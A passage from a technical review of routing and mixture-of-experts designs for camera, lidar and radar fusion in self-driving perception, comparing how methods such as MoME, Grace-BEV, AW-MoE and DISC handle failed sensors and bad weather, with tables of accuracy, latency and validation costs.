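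The hand-written table ran only one branch, yet it came within a point of the attention gate, which ran three. Small differences mean little here, since the published selection rates are all multiples of about 0.66%, which implies a test of only about 151 inputs. Malawade and colleagues set the single-branch option aside because relying on one branch would leave the system vulnerable if a sensor failed. They did not test one network as large as the seven branches combined.

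### Routing around a failed sensor

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoME, a detector that routes at a finer level. MoME starts with a fixed set of vectors called object queries, each with a position around the car. A decoder compares a query with the sensor features and outputs either a detected object or nothing. MoME has three decoders, one for the camera, one for the lidar and one for both, and its router uses the sensor features near each query's position to choose that query's decoder. If the lidar covers only the road ahead, queries ahead of the car can use both sensors while queries behind it use the camera.

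To train the router, Park and colleagues first train the decoders on intact data and freeze them. They then delete the lidar data in a third of the examples and the camera data in another third. The correct decoder for each example follows from what they deleted, so nobody has to label it by hand.

The table compares MoME with CMT, a similar detector that has one decoder and was also trained with missing sensors. Scores are mean average precision in per cent. The last column shows how many queries the router sent to the decoder that uses both sensors.

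| Test condition | CMT | MoME | Sent to combined decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact sensors | 70.3 | 71.2 | 94% |
| No lidar (simulated) | 38.3 | 42.5 | 8% |
| No cameras (simulated) | 61.7 | 63.6 | 0% |
| Lidar limited to 120° ahead (simulated) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 38% |
| Mud on the cameras (simulated) | 65.0 | 65.6 | 81% |
| Fog (simulated) | 66.3 | 67.9 | 99% |
| Rain (real) | 70.5 | 72.2 | 99% |
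| Night (real) | 42.8 | 43.0 | 99% |

The comparison between MoME and CMT is at nearly equal size. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports that MoME adds only 2.5 million parameters to CMT's 86.6 million. MoME's decoders share their weights, so the router mainly chooses which data to use.

The largest gain came when two thirds of the car's surroundings had no lidar data, a partial failure that was absent from training. In that case, the router sent 62% of queries to the camera decoder. When Park and colleagues replaced this router with one that could draw on features from the whole scene, the score fell from 50.6% to 25.7%.

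In fog, rain and darkness, however, the router sent 99% of queries to the combined decoder, even more than with intact sensors, probably because it was trained to recognise missing data, not poor data. With so little switching, changing sensors cannot explain much of MoME's 1.7-point lead in real rain, and MoME was already 0.9 points ahead in ordinary conditions.

Zhang and colleagues built a newer system, Grace-BEV, for detectors that combine camera and lidar data in an overhead map of the road. One widely used detector of this kind, BEVFusion, scored 66.9% with both sensors working and 0.0% with only its cameras. Grace-BEV has two experts that project the camera images onto the map, one guided by lidar distances and one that works without them. A router blends the two experts' outputs based on the lidar features.

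Without lidar, Grace-BEV scored 32.8%, compared with 32.6% for a detector that uses only cameras. Routing therefore restored camera-only performance but added almost nothing to it, though that is still far better than detecting nothing when a car loses its lidar.

Zhang and colleagues also tested replacements for the router's weights in the finished system. Averaged over five simulated failures, the learned router scored 48.9%, the best hand-written rule 45.1%, equal weights 35.5% and random weights 34.5%. These gaps probably overstate the learned router's value, because the rest of the network had trained alongside it.

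The training mattered at least as much as the router. With no examples of missing lidar in training, the system scored 5.2% without lidar. Training the whole system at once gave a score of 41.6% even with intact sensors, compared with 68.3% when it was trained in stages. BEVFusion, with the same missing-sensor training and only 1.2 million fewer parameters, scored 12.1% without lidar, but the paper does not make clear whether it was also trained in stages. CMT, which has no router but about twice as many parameters, scored 37.8% in the same test.

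In the most severe simulated snow, which corrupted both the images and the lidar data, BEVFusion scored 0.5% and Grace-BEV scored 2.5%.

### One expert for each kind of weather

Bad weather usually leaves a sensor working but makes its data worse, so choosing the right expert becomes harder and mistakes can do more harm. Lin and colleagues' detector, AW-MoE, has seven weather experts and normally uses a camera to choose among them. They also tested it with a less accurate laser-based router. The table gives average precision in per cent and includes L4DR, the single-branch detector they built on, for comparison.

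| Weather | Laser router correct | AW-MoE, laser router | AW-MoE, camera router | L4DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 12.0% | 89.3 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| Fog | 51.9% | 11.4 | 95.3 | 88.6 |
| Light snow | 2.1% | 64.8 | 90.2 | 78.9 |
| Heavy snow | 58.3% | 63.6 | 64.0 | 51.9 |
| All weather | 71.3% | 52.8 | 83.9 | 78.0 |

With the laser router, the system did much worse overall than the single detector, but the harm depended on which expert replaced the right one. In overcast weather, the router usually chose the wrong expert, but this barely affected detection, which suggests that the overcast expert was unnecessary. In fog, the router chose wrongly about half the time, and this ruined detection.

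Running the camera router's top two choices of expert offers some protection against its mistakes. In ambiguous weather, where mistakes are more likely, this raised average precision from 53.3% to 55.8% on a stricter test of box position.

The tests used real weather, and all seven kinds appeared in training. AW-MoE was larger than L4DR, with 143 million parameters against 60 million, and it also used a new data augmentation method. Its experts began as copies of one branch trained on all the weather. That branch would have been the natural generalist to compare them with, but Lin and colleagues do not report its score.

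Other work on road scenes favours the generalist. *ACDC* (2021) provides 4,006 real images, divided equally among fog, night, rain and snow, and compares experts trained on one condition with models trained on all four. Each expert therefore has only about a quarter of the data. *LiDSeg* (2026), a segmentation system, reports that a shared encoder trained on every condition beat condition-specific experts at night by up to 12.0 points, even though fog, rain and snow influenced its training more than night did.

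Designers can also build specialisation into an expert's structure, which may reduce how much it has to learn from scarce data. In *C2FXNet*, the fog expert contains an operation that restores fine detail, while the clear-weather expert is just two ordinary convolutional layers.

### Switching only the normalisation statistics

The simplest form of selection keeps one network and changes a few stored numbers in its normalisation layers. In the common version, batch normalisation, a layer turns each feature *x* into

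$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

where μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance, estimated from training images, γ and β are the learned scale and offset, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in clear weather, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in fog. A value of 7 in a foggy image is above average for fog. Ignoring γ, β and ε, normalising it with the fog statistics gives +1, but the clear-weather statistics give −1.5, as if the value were below average.

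*An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions* (Mirza, Masana and colleagues, 2022) introduces DISC, a method that stores a separate set of means and variances for each kind of weather. DISC passes unlabelled pictures of fog through a frozen detector, records the new statistics and inserts them whenever fog returns. A layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 by 3 filters has 589,824 weights, but DISC stores only 512 numbers for it per kind of weather. Putting the clear-weather statistics back restores the original detector exactly.

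They tested DISC on real driving pictures with simulated fog, rain and snow, all at high severity. DISC had already collected statistics from the same kinds of simulated weather, and the experimenters told it which weather each picture showed. These are the mean average precision scores after all four conditions:

| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Detector trained on clear weather only | 51.8 |
| DISC | 59.7 |
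| Separate detector for each condition | 71.4 |
| One detector trained on all conditions | 97.2 |

The generalist had the same architecture as DISC and did far better. It also beat the separate detectors, even though those always had the correct weather label. Mirza and colleagues describe the scores as averages over the four conditions, but another entry in the same results is too low to be such an average, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

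A different advantage of DISC is that it needs labelled pictures only for clear weather, while the generalist needs them for every condition. DISC is therefore most useful to an engineer who has plenty of pictures taken in fog but no labels for them.

A wrong weather label often did little harm. The rain and snow statistics worked about as well as or better than the clear-weather ones in every condition. But using fog statistics on snow lowered the score, and using a whole fog detector on snow lowered it much more. *Sit Back and Relax* (2023) extends the idea by storing a different γ and β for each kind of weather. It learns them in one pass through unlabelled images by bringing the features' statistics closer to their clear-weather values.

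### Latency, memory and validation

Malawade and colleagues measured their system on an Nvidia Drive PX2, a computer designed for cars. The figures are for one input.

| System | Latency (ms) | Memory (MB) | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion of all four sensors | 36.9 | 750 | 1.6 |
| HydraFusion, three branches | 73.0 | 1,080 | 3.3 |
| Late fusion of all four sensors | 84.3 | 1,239 | 3.8 |
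| HydraFusion, five branches | 107.3 | 1,390 | 4.9 |

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres while three branches run, and 1 metre while early fusion runs. The three-branch figure is for the case where the gate selects the branches that need the most computation.

Routing adds less delay when the experts share most of the network. MoME took 274 milliseconds per input, compared with 270 for its single-decoder baseline and 310 for running all three decoders. Grace-BEV added 0.05 milliseconds to BEVFusion's 40.8, although that was on a data-centre processor. AW-MoE, which runs only one expert at a time, processed 12.4 frames per second, compared with 13.9 for its baseline. Its main drawback is the storage needed for its seven experts.

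Validation may be a larger burden than computation. Testing a generalist in seven kinds of weather takes seven sets of tests, but testing seven experts takes 49, because the router could send any weather to any expert. Mirza and colleagues tested all 16 combinations for their four conditions. AW-MoE's very different results in overcast weather and fog show why engineers also need to test each expert in weather meant for another.

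With seven experts, there are also 42 possible switches from one expert to another. In patchy fog, a router might alternate between two experts, and a pedestrian whom only one of them detects could appear and disappear from frame to frame. Average precision does not measure this flicker. Malawade and colleagues suggest gates that take account of time, and they leave an evaluation of safety to future work. Engineers also cannot treat a router's weights as a ready-made warning that a sensor is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues point out that Grace-BEV's router learns whatever blend helps detection, not a calibrated estimate of how reliable the lidar is.

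Separate experts make some updates easier to check. If an engineer adds a snow expert and leaves the others frozen, the clear-weather expert behaves as before, whereas retraining a generalist on snow could change its behaviour in any weather. The engineer still has to retest the router, because it could now send other inputs to the snow expert by mistake.

### Field results

None of these studies reports field results from a company that operates vehicles. The closest is the Freiburg robot's forest drive, which was a university experiment. HydraFusion ran on a car computer using recorded data, and MoME, Grace-BEV, AW-MoE and DISC also used recorded drives, some with simulated faults or weather.

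*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, describes research designs for driving, such as a network with one expert per sensor and a system that combines position estimates from several cameras. Volkswagen researchers co-wrote *Using Mixture of Expert Models to Gain Insights into Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitskaya, Hubschneider and colleagues, 2020), but its aim was to make a network's decisions easier to interpret. Companies may well use condition-based routing without publishing the results. An engineer therefore cannot learn from these studies how often a router picks the wrong expert in daily traffic, or what happens on the road when it does.
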